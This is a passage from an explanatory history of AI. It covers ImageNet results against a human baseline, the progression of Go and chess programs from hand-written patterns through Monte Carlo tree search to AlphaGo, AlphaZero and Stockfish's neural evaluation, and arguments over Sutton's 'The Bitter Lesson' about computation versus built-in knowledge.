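New training methods are a weaker explanation. Backpropagation and convolutional networks dated from the 1980s. Neither the Lugano networks nor AlexNet used the unsupervised pretraining that had helped start the revival of deep networks in speech recognition, and the Lugano networks also did without rectified units and dropout. But AlexNet was a much larger network on a harder task, and the experiment might have been impractical without the six-fold gain in training speed from rectified units. Dropout probably mattered most in the two large layers that held nearly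 all the weights.

Processors best explain the timing. Data made the large network worth training, and the new methods made it train faster and generalise better. But most of what AlexNet needed, including the images and the programming language, was available at the first contest in 2010. The two-year delay was probably partly because few groups were then willing to try a large network.

### The contest after 2012 and the human score

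Most teams in 2013 entered deep convolutional networks, and almost all did in 2014.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2% | Hand-made |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | Hand-made |
| 2012 | AlexNet, contest data only | 16.4% | Learned |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Learned |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Learned |

The images for this task stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, so the drop in error from 16.4% to 6.7% came from better and larger networks, not from more labelled data. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives error rates of 3.57% for the 2015 winner, ResNet, and 2.25% for the 2017 winner, SENet. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

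People often compare these figures with a human error rate of about 5%, which comes from one person's results. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures of each. Their first volunteer practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second volunteer practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. About half of those errors occurred because the volunteer had not thought of the right category.

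People and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. Confusions between similar categories, such as breeds of dog, made up 37% of the first volunteer's mistakes but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or toys of the object. A person can see well and still be unable to tell two terriers apart, so the contest's choice of categories favoured the machine.

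*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published error rate below the human figure of 5.1%, at 4.94%. ResNet, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits with being first, came later that year. The difference between 4.94% and 5.1% amounts to two or three of the volunteer's 1,500 images, far too few to show which was more accurate. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that its result does not show that machines are better than people at object recognition in general. ResNet's error rate of 3.57% was more clearly below that one volunteer's.

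By 2017 the ImageNet test could measure little further improvement. About 0.3% of the labels were wrong, and in the human study GoogLeNet misclassified another 1.6% of the images because they showed several objects without indicating which one the label named. Together these account for 1.9% of images, not far below SENet's total error of 2.25%.

In 2025 and 2026, general-purpose AI models routinely name the main object in an ordinary photograph. They also read text in images and answer questions about the images. Many of these models learned from pictures paired with text from the web instead of labels that people chose for the purpose. Many also use transformers, a type of network with fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. Researchers now test the models on harder material, such as charts, technical diagrams and the positions of objects in cluttered scenes.

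## How did Go and chess programs move to learned evaluation?

Researchers soon extended convolutional networks like AlexNet from photographs to Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Each player tries to control more of the grid than the other. Players capture a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

### Go programs built on patterns

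Many Faces of Go, which won the US computer Go competition in 1988, 1991 and 1992, was partly an expert system. *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) describes about 200 rules for suggesting moves, a library of over 36,000 moves in standard corner sequences, and hundreds of patterns of 8 × 8 points with follow-up moves. After ten years of part-time work by one person, the program ranked 13 kyu. Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, and dan ranks then count up, so 13 kyu is well below the level of a strong club player.

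A chess program gets a rough score by counting pieces, but in Go the score depends on which stones will survive. A group is permanently safe once it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Until then, a program has to work out whether the group can still make two eyes or connect to a safe group. The Go program Many Faces gave each point a value from +1 to −1, depending on who controlled it. If it wrongly counted a 15-stone group as safe, its score was off by about 30 points.

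This analysis was so slow that the program examined fewer than 100 positions per move, compared with 100,000 for a chess program on a personal computer. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, pointed out that programs were still weak at 9 × 9 Go, even though it has only about 10<sup>40</sup> positions and chess has about 10<sup>50</sup>. They concluded that the main obstacle was evaluation.

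The free program GNU Go also relied on patterns, which its developers typed as small diagrams of friendly stones, enemy stones and empty points. A pattern could also have conditions, such as requiring that the opponent be unable to capture the new stone. GNU Go's *The Pattern Code* describes a pattern that correctly recognised two groups as connected, but matched twice in a position where the opponent could break one of the links. The developers added another pattern to block the first. XCON's maintainers had faced the same kind of interaction between rules.

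Fotland tried to collect patterns automatically by having his program replay professional games. Whenever the program had not considered the professional's move, it saved the surrounding stones as a new pattern. The method was much less useful than he had expected, because many of these moves depended on fights too large for the pattern or on reading far ahead.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Another way to score a position is to play the rest of the game at random many times and count the wins. Each random game, called a rollout, requires very little beyond the rules. In the simplest version that GNU Go's manual describes, the program picks any legal move with equal probability but never fills its own single-point eyes. By 2001 a very simple program of this type could beat much more complex ones on the 9 × 9 board, according to Bouzy and Cazenave.

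Plain rollouts spend as much time on bad moves as on good ones. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published ways to combine rollouts with a search tree. Monte Carlo tree search repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a position outside the tree, add it.
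3. Play a rollout from there to the end of the game.
4. Update the win rate of every move on the path.

The tree grows deepest where the moves look best, and the win rates become more accurate as it grows.

A tournament in Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, shows roughly how much Monte Carlo tree search improved Go programs. It used Elo ratings, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. GNU Go, which used older search methods, was rated 431. Four programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were rated from 1,148 to 1,929, and the best two held the rank of 6 dan on an internet Go server.

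Hardware explains part of this difference, since GNU Go ran on one processor and the others on 8 to 32. The best programs also used more Go knowledge than the basic method requires. One early program, MoGo, guided its rollouts with patterns of 3 × 3 points, and Crazy Stone, the highest-rated of the four, had learned from experts' games which moves to consider. Haqiqat (2018) writes that specialised knowledge contributed significantly to the success of many such programs.

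### AlphaGo

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added deep convolutional networks. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, so the search could concentrate on a few moves. A value network estimated who would win.

| Part | Training data | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 28.4 million positions from strong players' online games | 3 weeks |
| Self-play policy network | About 1.3 million games between the policy network and earlier versions of itself | 1 day |
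| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | 1 week |

Each of these runs used 50 graphics cards. AlphaGo also had a much simpler rollout policy, a weighted sum of small pattern features fitted to human games. It predicted the human's move only 24% of the time, compared with 55–57% for the policy network, but took 2 microseconds to choose a move instead of 3 milliseconds.

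The value network needed its own training data because it overfitted when trained on whole human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on the test data. When it was trained on one position from each self-play game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

At each step down the tree, AlphaGo chose the move with the highest value of

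Q + c × P × √N<sub>total</sub> / (1 + N)

- Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
- P is the policy network's probability for the move.
- N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N<sub>total</sub> is the number for all moves from that position.
- c sets how much the search explores. AlphaGo used 5.

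Suppose the search has tried move A 90 times and move B 10 times. A has an average of 0.10 and a probability of 0.5, and B has an average of 0.08 and a probability of 0.1. A scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.5 × 10 / 91 = 0.37, and B scores 0.08 + 5 × 0.1 × 10 / 11 = 0.53. The search tries B next, although its average is lower. If B's average stays at 0.08, the search returns to A after six more simulations of B.

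When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. After all the simulations, it played the move the search had tried most often. The policy network trained only on human moves worked better in the search than the self-play version, although the self-play version won more than 80% of their games without search. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

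The researchers also measured AlphaGo's strength with parts removed.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with policy and value networks, no rollouts | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts, no value network | 2,416 |
| All parts, on one machine | 2,890 |
| All parts, on many machines | 3,140 |

Search and evaluation together added 1,373 points to the policy network. Search and rollouts alone added about 900 of these, and the value network added the rest.

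In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. It ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics cards. In March 2016 a version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. That version used 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks.

People had supplied the rules of Go, the search method and 160,000 human games for the policy network, and had designed many of its inputs. The network received the board as 48 grids, which recorded such things as the number of empty points next to a group and whether a move would win a ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the board. A version with only 12 grids, which showed the stones and the order of recent moves, predicted human moves almost as well (54.7% correct instead of 55.4%). But without search it won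 only 30% of its games against the full network, so the other inputs mattered more for play than for predicting human moves.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network that outputs both move probabilities and an estimate of who will win in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network's input was the stones on the board, the last few positions and whose turn it was. The search used the same selection formula as AlphaGo but no rollouts.

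The network started with random weights and improved through a loop:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move.
2. For every position, the program stores how the search divided its simulations among the moves, and who eventually won.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict both, using positions from the last 500,000 games.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

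The training loss, which the third step reduces, is

loss = (z − v)<sup>2</sup> − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖<sup>2</sup>

Here z is the game's result (+1 or −1) and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is the share of the search's simulations that went to that move, and p is the probability the network assigned to it. The last term slightly penalizes large weights θ to limit overfitting.

Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the search gives the first move 0.4 of its simulations and the second 0.6. The middle term is −(0.4 × log 0.7 + 0.6 × log 0.3) = 0.87. It would be lowest, at 0.67, if the network's probabilities matched those shares. If the network estimated the game's outcome at 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64.

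The loop works because the network with search chooses better moves than the network alone. The network then learns to choose those moves without search, which strengthens the next round of search. Samuel's checkers program had also learned from its own look-ahead, and TD-Gammon from its own games. Unlike them, AlphaGo Zero learned which moves to consider as well as how to score positions.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. At about 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, playing those games one after another would have taken over 12 years. The trained program then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 TPUs to the older version's 48.

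That score doesn't show how much AlphaGo Zero gained by doing without human games, because its network also had a better design. It used residual blocks, the layers with shortcut connections found in the image-recognition network ResNet. When the researchers trained several designs on the same self-play games, residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

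Two other comparisons are fairer. In the first, the team trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it after less than a day of self-play training. Tesauro's backgammon experiments had also found that the network that imitated humans better played worse. The second comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which had the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used the older hand-made inputs. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. Human knowledge was therefore unnecessary for this level of play, and may have held Master back.

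Search still mattered greatly. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search but only 3,055 using its network alone, slightly below the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui. AlphaGo Zero also learned about ladders surprisingly late, given that human beginners learn them early. In AlphaGo, information about ladders had been built into the input.

### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

Chess seemed to suit this approach less well. A queen can cross the board in one move, and the rules for pawns and castling depend on the square. Programs that combined neural networks with alpha-beta search had not been able to compete with those that used faster, hand-made evaluation functions, and traditional Monte Carlo tree search was also much weaker than alpha-beta in chess.

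In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Their program, AlphaZero, updated one network continually instead of testing each new version, and it no longer used the symmetry of the Go board. Plaat points out that it needed a separate network for each game, and that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

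Training used 5,000 TPUs to play games and 64 newer ones to adjust the weights. The table gives the results of 100-game matches against the leading chess program Stockfish, the shogi program Elmo, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
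| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

The short training times are unimpressive given the number of chips used. The chess match conditions were also open to criticism. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions. It had one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already searched, too little for the about 4.2 billion it examined in a minute at 70 million a second. In a fuller paper in *Science* in 2018, DeepMind addressed much of this criticism with longer games and more memory for Stockfish, and AlphaZero still won clearly.

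AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second. Silver and colleagues suggest why its network worked better with Monte Carlo tree search than earlier networks had with alpha-beta. Neural networks occasionally make large errors in evaluating a position. Alpha-beta looks for the best score each side can force, so one such error can determine which move it chooses. Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations of many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out.

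People gave all three programs the rules, a search method and a network whose layout matched the board. The programs' other inputs differed.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | None | None |
| Network input | Stones, recent moves and hand-made features | Stones, recent positions, whose turn | Pieces, recent positions, and details the rules require, such as castling rights |
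| Use of board symmetry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware in play | 176 graphics cards and 1,202 processors, or 48 TPUs | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |

### How Stockfish replaced its evaluation

The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat scored a position with a weighted sum, like Shannon's formula but with far more features, including pawn structure and king safety. People had designed the features and tuned the weights partly by hand and partly automatically.

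In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that ran on ordinary processors. It was an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a type first used in shogi programs. Its input is a long list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a white knight is on a certain square. Each unit in the first layer adds up the weights of the facts that are true. When a knight moves to an empty square, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, so the program updates each sum by subtracting one weight and adding another instead of recalculating it. This saves a lot of work in a search, where successive positions usually differ by one move.

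Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over the hand-made evaluation in 60,000 fast games, and 89 points in 40,000 slower ones. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new version searched about half as many positions a second, so its more accurate evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. In the 1990s, the same tradeoff between speed and accuracy had favoured simple formulas.

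The network had learned from the scores a chess engine gave to millions of positions after a moderately deep search. It could therefore detect immediately some of what the engine had found only by looking several moves ahead.

The hand-made evaluation didn't disappear immediately. Later in August 2020, the developers limited the network to positions with roughly equal material and used the faster old formula for the rest. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, this gained about 20 Elo points. Stockfish 16.1, the first release after the developers deleted the old formula in 2023, was up to 27 points stronger than the one before, but it also had an improved main network and a second, smaller one for easily decided positions. The deletion evidently did no serious harm, though the total doesn't show whether it helped. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*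 (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as using handcrafted evaluation functions, which is out of date.

By September 2026 the latest version was Stockfish 19, up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18. Its developers had removed the smaller network and added inputs to the main one that describe pairs of pawns, so people still design some of the features. They trained the main network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. Stockfish's evaluation now comes largely from a program that learned by self-play, but its search is still alpha-beta.

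That combination has overtaken Leela itself. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from an independent list of April 2026, with Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. At that difference, Stockfish would be expected to score about 77% against Leela. The ratings depend on the hardware, and Leela's larger network benefits more from graphics cards. Even so, they suggest that the old Stockfish's main weakness against AlphaZero was its evaluation rather than alpha-beta search.

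### Chess without search

A large enough network can play strong chess without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion labelled moves. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates from the position alone. The program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

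Ruoss and colleagues describe its rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess as grandmaster level. Lichess ratings can't be compared with the computer ratings above because they come from a different pool of players.

The transformer does not search when it plays, but its training labels came from Stockfish, which used both search and its own network to produce them. The experiment shows that a network can learn to approximate what a search would find, even in positions it has never encountered, but not that a program could learn to play this well without search at any stage. AlphaGo Zero also trained its network on the results of search, but it ran the searches itself.

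How the network learns from the labels also matters. The 2024 model divided the chance of winning into intervals and learned to predict the right one. If the right interval was 60–61%, an answer of 59–60% counted as just as wrong as 5–6%. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same data but spread each label over neighbouring intervals, so that near misses were penalized less. With this change, the largest transformer closed the gap to an AlphaZero-style program that ran 400 simulations per move, as measured on 10,000 chess puzzles. The original version had beaten that program only when the program played without search.

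*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes transformers built to play well rather than to copy a search. One of them, with about 240 million weights, found the only move that held the draw in a fortress and rated the position as drawn. A fortress is a position in which the weaker side can't win but the stronger side can't break through. Fortresses are difficult for programs that rely on search, because a lead in material can be scored as a win however many moves ahead they search.

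## Does computation always beat built-in human knowledge?

The best-known answer, from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), is that computation beats built-in human knowledge in the long run. Richard Sutton, who had earlier developed TD(λ), the algorithm that trained TD-Gammon, based this conclusion on 70 years of AI research. His essay appeared a little over a year after AlphaZero had learned Go, chess and shogi without human games. He gave historical examples rather than measurements, but other researchers have tried to quantify how much of the progress came from computing power.

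### The argument of *The Bitter Lesson*

Sutton argues in four steps:

1. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a task into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which uses far more computation through search and learning.

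The argument depends on computation getting exponentially cheaper. If computers never improved, researchers would have few ways to make a program better except by adding knowledge. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. A method that can use the extra computation may then overtake one that can't.

Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation don't have to conflict. In practice they tend to, because researchers have limited time, become committed to one approach, and complicate their programs in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He therefore recommends building in only the methods a program can use to make discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

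### Sutton's four cases

Of the four cases, Go best supports the claim that computation beats built-in human knowledge. Programs with hand-written patterns lost to Monte Carlo tree search, and AlphaGo Zero later beat a program of the same design that had first been trained on human games. Chess supports search, although grandmasters helped set the values in Deep Blue's evaluation function. In vision, learned features replaced SIFT, although Sutton acknowledges that convolution remained.

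Sutton's speech recognition example is partly wrong. He writes that statistical methods based on hidden Markov models won DARPA's competition in the 1970s and did much more computation than their rivals. But the winner, Harpy, relied on hand-written rules instead of transition probabilities, and it needed less computation than the other entrants. Statistical methods replaced such rules only later.

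The second and third steps are also too strong as general statements. Built-in knowledge doesn't always help at first. IBM gained nothing by adding parts of speech to its language model. Built-in knowledge also doesn't always become a handicap. Tesauro kept hand-made features in every numbered version of TD-Gammon, and Stockfish's developers were still designing inputs for its neural network in 2026.

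The record shows only that, in all four fields, programs eventually did better with learned judgements than with ones people had written down, such as how much a chess piece is worth or which brightness changes identify an object. People still supplied the rules of the game, the search procedure and the layout of the network.

### How much did computing power contribute?

For *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. For each field they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to the same change in predicted performance. The "variation explained" measures how closely the results follow the line.

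| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go, since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error lower by 0.30–0.36 °F | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the time trend | 33 |

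A gain of 242 Elo points is large, but each further gain of that size requires another tenfold increase.

Computing power did not necessarily cause 88% of the progress in chess, because algorithms improved over the same years. According to the paper, the computing power of chess programs grew by 38% a year, or about tenfold every seven years. If faster hardware had added 162 Elo points in each of those periods and better algorithms another 80, the line would still show a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and computing power would appear to explain nearly all the progress. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

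They defend the causal reading by noting that people in these fields test it directly. Weather forecasters, for example, let a model run for longer than it normally could and check whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that more computation helps, but not how much of the past progress it explains.

Another problem with the chess figures is that they measure computing power in positions searched per second, which depends on the program as well as the hardware. When Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, it searched about half as many positions per second. On the fitted line, that should have lowered its rating by about 73 Elo points, but the rating rose by about 90. The paper also gives two very different figures for the total growth in chess computing, a hundred-million-fold and 140-fold. Only the first is consistent with growth of 38% a year since 1957.

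Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a test showing that better algorithms can greatly improve play without better hardware. According to the test, a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer, three years before Deep Blue beat him with vastly more hardware.

In weather forecasting, more computation made human knowledge more useful rather than competing with it. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, as forecasters used more computing power to solve equations that physicists had written. Since 2023, learned weather models have matched or beaten physics-based ones on many measures, though they usually train on past weather records that physics-based models helped to reconstruct.

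### Algorithms and compute in image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to separate algorithms from computing power. They extended a dataset of 124 image-recognition models tested on ImageNet and fitted a formula for the share of images a model classifies correctly on its first guess:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, C stands for effective compute and D for effective data. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. Effective compute depends on the year as well as on the calculation used in training:

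C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

The year term represents better algorithms. Each year adds 0.159 to C, the same as multiplying the compute by about 2.8, so the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every eight months. The published estimate, averaged over many resampled versions of the data, is nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

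They divided the credit for an improvement using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. Suppose an old model is right 60% of the time. A better algorithm alone would raise this to 70%, more compute alone to 65%, and both together to 85%. The algorithm adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 15 points. Compute adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is 10.

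By this method, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and compute for 35%. From ResNet-50 to ViT-e, a very large transformer for images, algorithms account for 34%, compute for 41% and additional data for 25%. Compute and data became more important relative to algorithms over time.

The estimate is rough. The year term includes anything else that improved steadily, and the formula assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress because the data are too few to detect changes in it. Another method compares how much compute old and new models need to reach a fixed accuracy, but the result depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% and every 0.7 months for 88%. The second figure is so short because early models could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute.

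Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. When Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer the same amount of compute as Bell Labs' 1989 digit network, the transformer performed poorly. Its later success therefore depended on both the design and the hardware, and any division of credit between them is partly a convention.

Researchers can separate the effects of hardware and software more cleanly when they can run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study that did this with linear optimisation programs from about 2001 to 2020. Faster hardware sped the programs up about 20 times, while better algorithms sped them up 9 times on one type of problem and 50 times on another. They also cite an analysis of chess that attributes about twice as much progress to hardware as to software, a much smaller difference than 88% to 12%.

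None of these figures tests Sutton's claim directly. They divide progress between computing power and algorithms, whereas his claim contrasts general methods with knowledge of a particular task. Residual connections and rectified units are algorithmic improvements that people invented, but they contain no knowledge of dogs or traffic signs. Algorithms could therefore account for a large share of progress without contradicting the essay, provided they are general.

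### What researchers wrote about their own work

In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) sampled about 200 papers a year from computer vision's main conference between 2005 and 2024. Three language models used the titles and abstracts to score each paper from 0 to 10 on five aspects of Sutton's argument, such as whether it emphasized learning over engineering and whether its method could use more computation. Scores on these two aspects rose, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for emphasizing search over hand-made heuristics did not rise similarly.

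Papers with higher total scores often received more citations. In 2015, each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations, and the scores explained 17% of the variation in citations. In most other years they explained less than 10%, and in 2021 almost none.

No human expert checked the scores, and an abstract may leave out much of the hand-made design in a paper. The instructions also counted gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, as a form of search, which makes the search score hard to interpret. At best, the study shows that the field moved in the direction Sutton describes and that researchers rewarded the move with citations. Citations are weak evidence that a method works better, since researchers also cite what is fashionable.

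### Did human design disappear or move?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week after it appeared, in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that deep learning still needs human ingenuity, but now in the network's layout, the training procedure, and the dataset and its labels. One example is a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make that error, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different light. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or collect and label enough images for the network to learn the correction. Brooks counts both as building in knowledge.

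Labels are human knowledge, but collecting them avoids much of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. ImageNet's labellers only had to recognise an object, whereas MYCIN's experts had to help turn their reasoning into rules.

Brooks also says that if a network had to learn that objects can appear anywhere in an image, instead of having this built in through convolution, training would take many times more computation. This was a good objection when computation was scarce, as the failure of Karpathy's miniature transformer suggests. But with much more data and computation, vision transformers have matched or beaten convolutional networks despite having less built-in knowledge of images, as Sutton's argument predicts.

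The objection about cost has held up better. Brooks noted in 2019 that chips were improving more slowly and that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Total computing power has kept growing anyway, partly because companies spend far more on it. Thompson and colleagues found that builders in the five fields they studied had also paid to expand computing power faster than hardware improved. So Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper explains only part of the growth, and spending can't rise exponentially forever.

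An economist writing for Econlib in 2026 takes a position between the two, accepting that scaling works but saying that human insight has moved from encoding intelligence directly to steering systems that learn. One example is training in which people rate a language model's answers. A reader, Brent Buckner, replied that calling for better general learning algorithms doesn't refute Sutton, and that AI companies are also trying to automate inventing such algorithms.

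### What AlphaZero had built in

After AlphaGo Zero, Quanta Magazine (2018) summed up the new attitude towards giving programs human knowledge as "Don't bother." The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that such programs were far from blank slates. A true blank slate would start with almost nothing except a way to learn from experience. Marcus treats a system's abilities as depending on its experience and on its built-in algorithms, knowledge and ways of representing a task.

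DeepMind built the rules of Go, the board's structure and symmetry, convolution and tree search into AlphaGo Zero. Its earlier program for Atari video games had much less built in. That program received the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, but had no rules or search. Marcus infers that AlphaGo Zero's strength came partly from its extra structure.

That is probably right about tree search, since AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without it. But Sutton counts search as one of the two general methods that make use of computation, so its importance also supports his essay. The rules are a better example of built-in knowledge. DeepMind's MuZero, announced in 2019, matched AlphaZero without a built-in simulator of the game. The surrounding system supplied the legal moves in the current position, but MuZero learned to predict what would follow from them. It still used a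 tree search that people had written.

Marcus also points out that someone who knows Go can play on a board of a different size or say whether a position is symmetrical, but AlphaZero could do neither without further work. The trained program was limited in how general it was, even though the training method worked for three games.

### Are the cases selected?

Sutton chose his four cases in hindsight, and all of them are successes for computation. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts to scale a method. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried its Atari program on Go and didn't report that it failed. He has no evidence for this, but the broader worry about unpublished failures is reasonable. Sutton also sets no date for "the long run", so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that there isn't enough computation yet.

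The cases share features that favour learning and search. Games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of them against itself. Speech recordings and images are plentiful, and people can check the programs' answers. Where examples are scarce, built-in knowledge can still help, as hand-designed filters did for the Lugano group's networks on toy photographs. The form of the data may matter too. Brown University (2026) reports that the lesson has long held in computer vision, but that models of three-dimensional objects seem to need far fewer examples than models of flat images. Developers trained one such 3D model on fewer than a million objects, and 150,000 scans can be enough for a model of medical CT images. Brown adds that this advantage still needs to be measured properly.

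The best reply to the charge that Sutton picked his examples in hindsight is a result that came after he wrote in 2019. Large language models, which use a fairly generic network and vast amounts of text, replaced many specialised language programs.

### Who supplied what?

The six systems below show how little the answer resembles a steady retreat of human knowledge.

| System | Features | Weights | Examples | Search |
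|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKG (1979) | Berliner | Berliner | None | Very little |
| Deep Blue (1997) | IBM's team and grandmasters | Mostly set by hand | Few; a minor part of tuning | Written by people, run on special chips |
| Neurogammon (1989) | People and the network | Backpropagation | Experts' games | Very little |
| TD-Gammon (1991–1995) | The network, plus hand-made features | TD(λ) and backpropagation | Its own games | One or two plies, written by people |
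| AlphaZero (2017) | The network, from the board and rules | Backpropagation | Its own games | Monte Carlo tree search, written by people |
| AlexNet (2012) | The network, in a layout people chose | Backpropagation | 1.2 million photographs labelled by people | None |

Deep Blue came after Neurogammon and TD-Gammon but learned much less, because fast search helped more in chess than in backgammon. AlexNet learned its own features but needed more human examples than any other system in the table. Only TD-Gammon and AlphaZero generated their own examples, and both played games in which they could determine the winner from the rules.

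### Do language models follow the lesson?

Language models use a lot of computation, but they first learn from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton disputed that they follow the bitter lesson. According to a commentary carried by MarketNews, he objects that human text is finite and that a model trained on it may take on human biases. He would prefer something closer to Alan Turing's idea of a "child machine", which learns through experience of the world.

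Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, had made a related argument earlier that year in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expected systems that imitate human data to reach the limits of that data, and proposed agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. The reward would be based on measured results in the world, such as an improvement in someone's health, rather than on a person's opinion of an answer.

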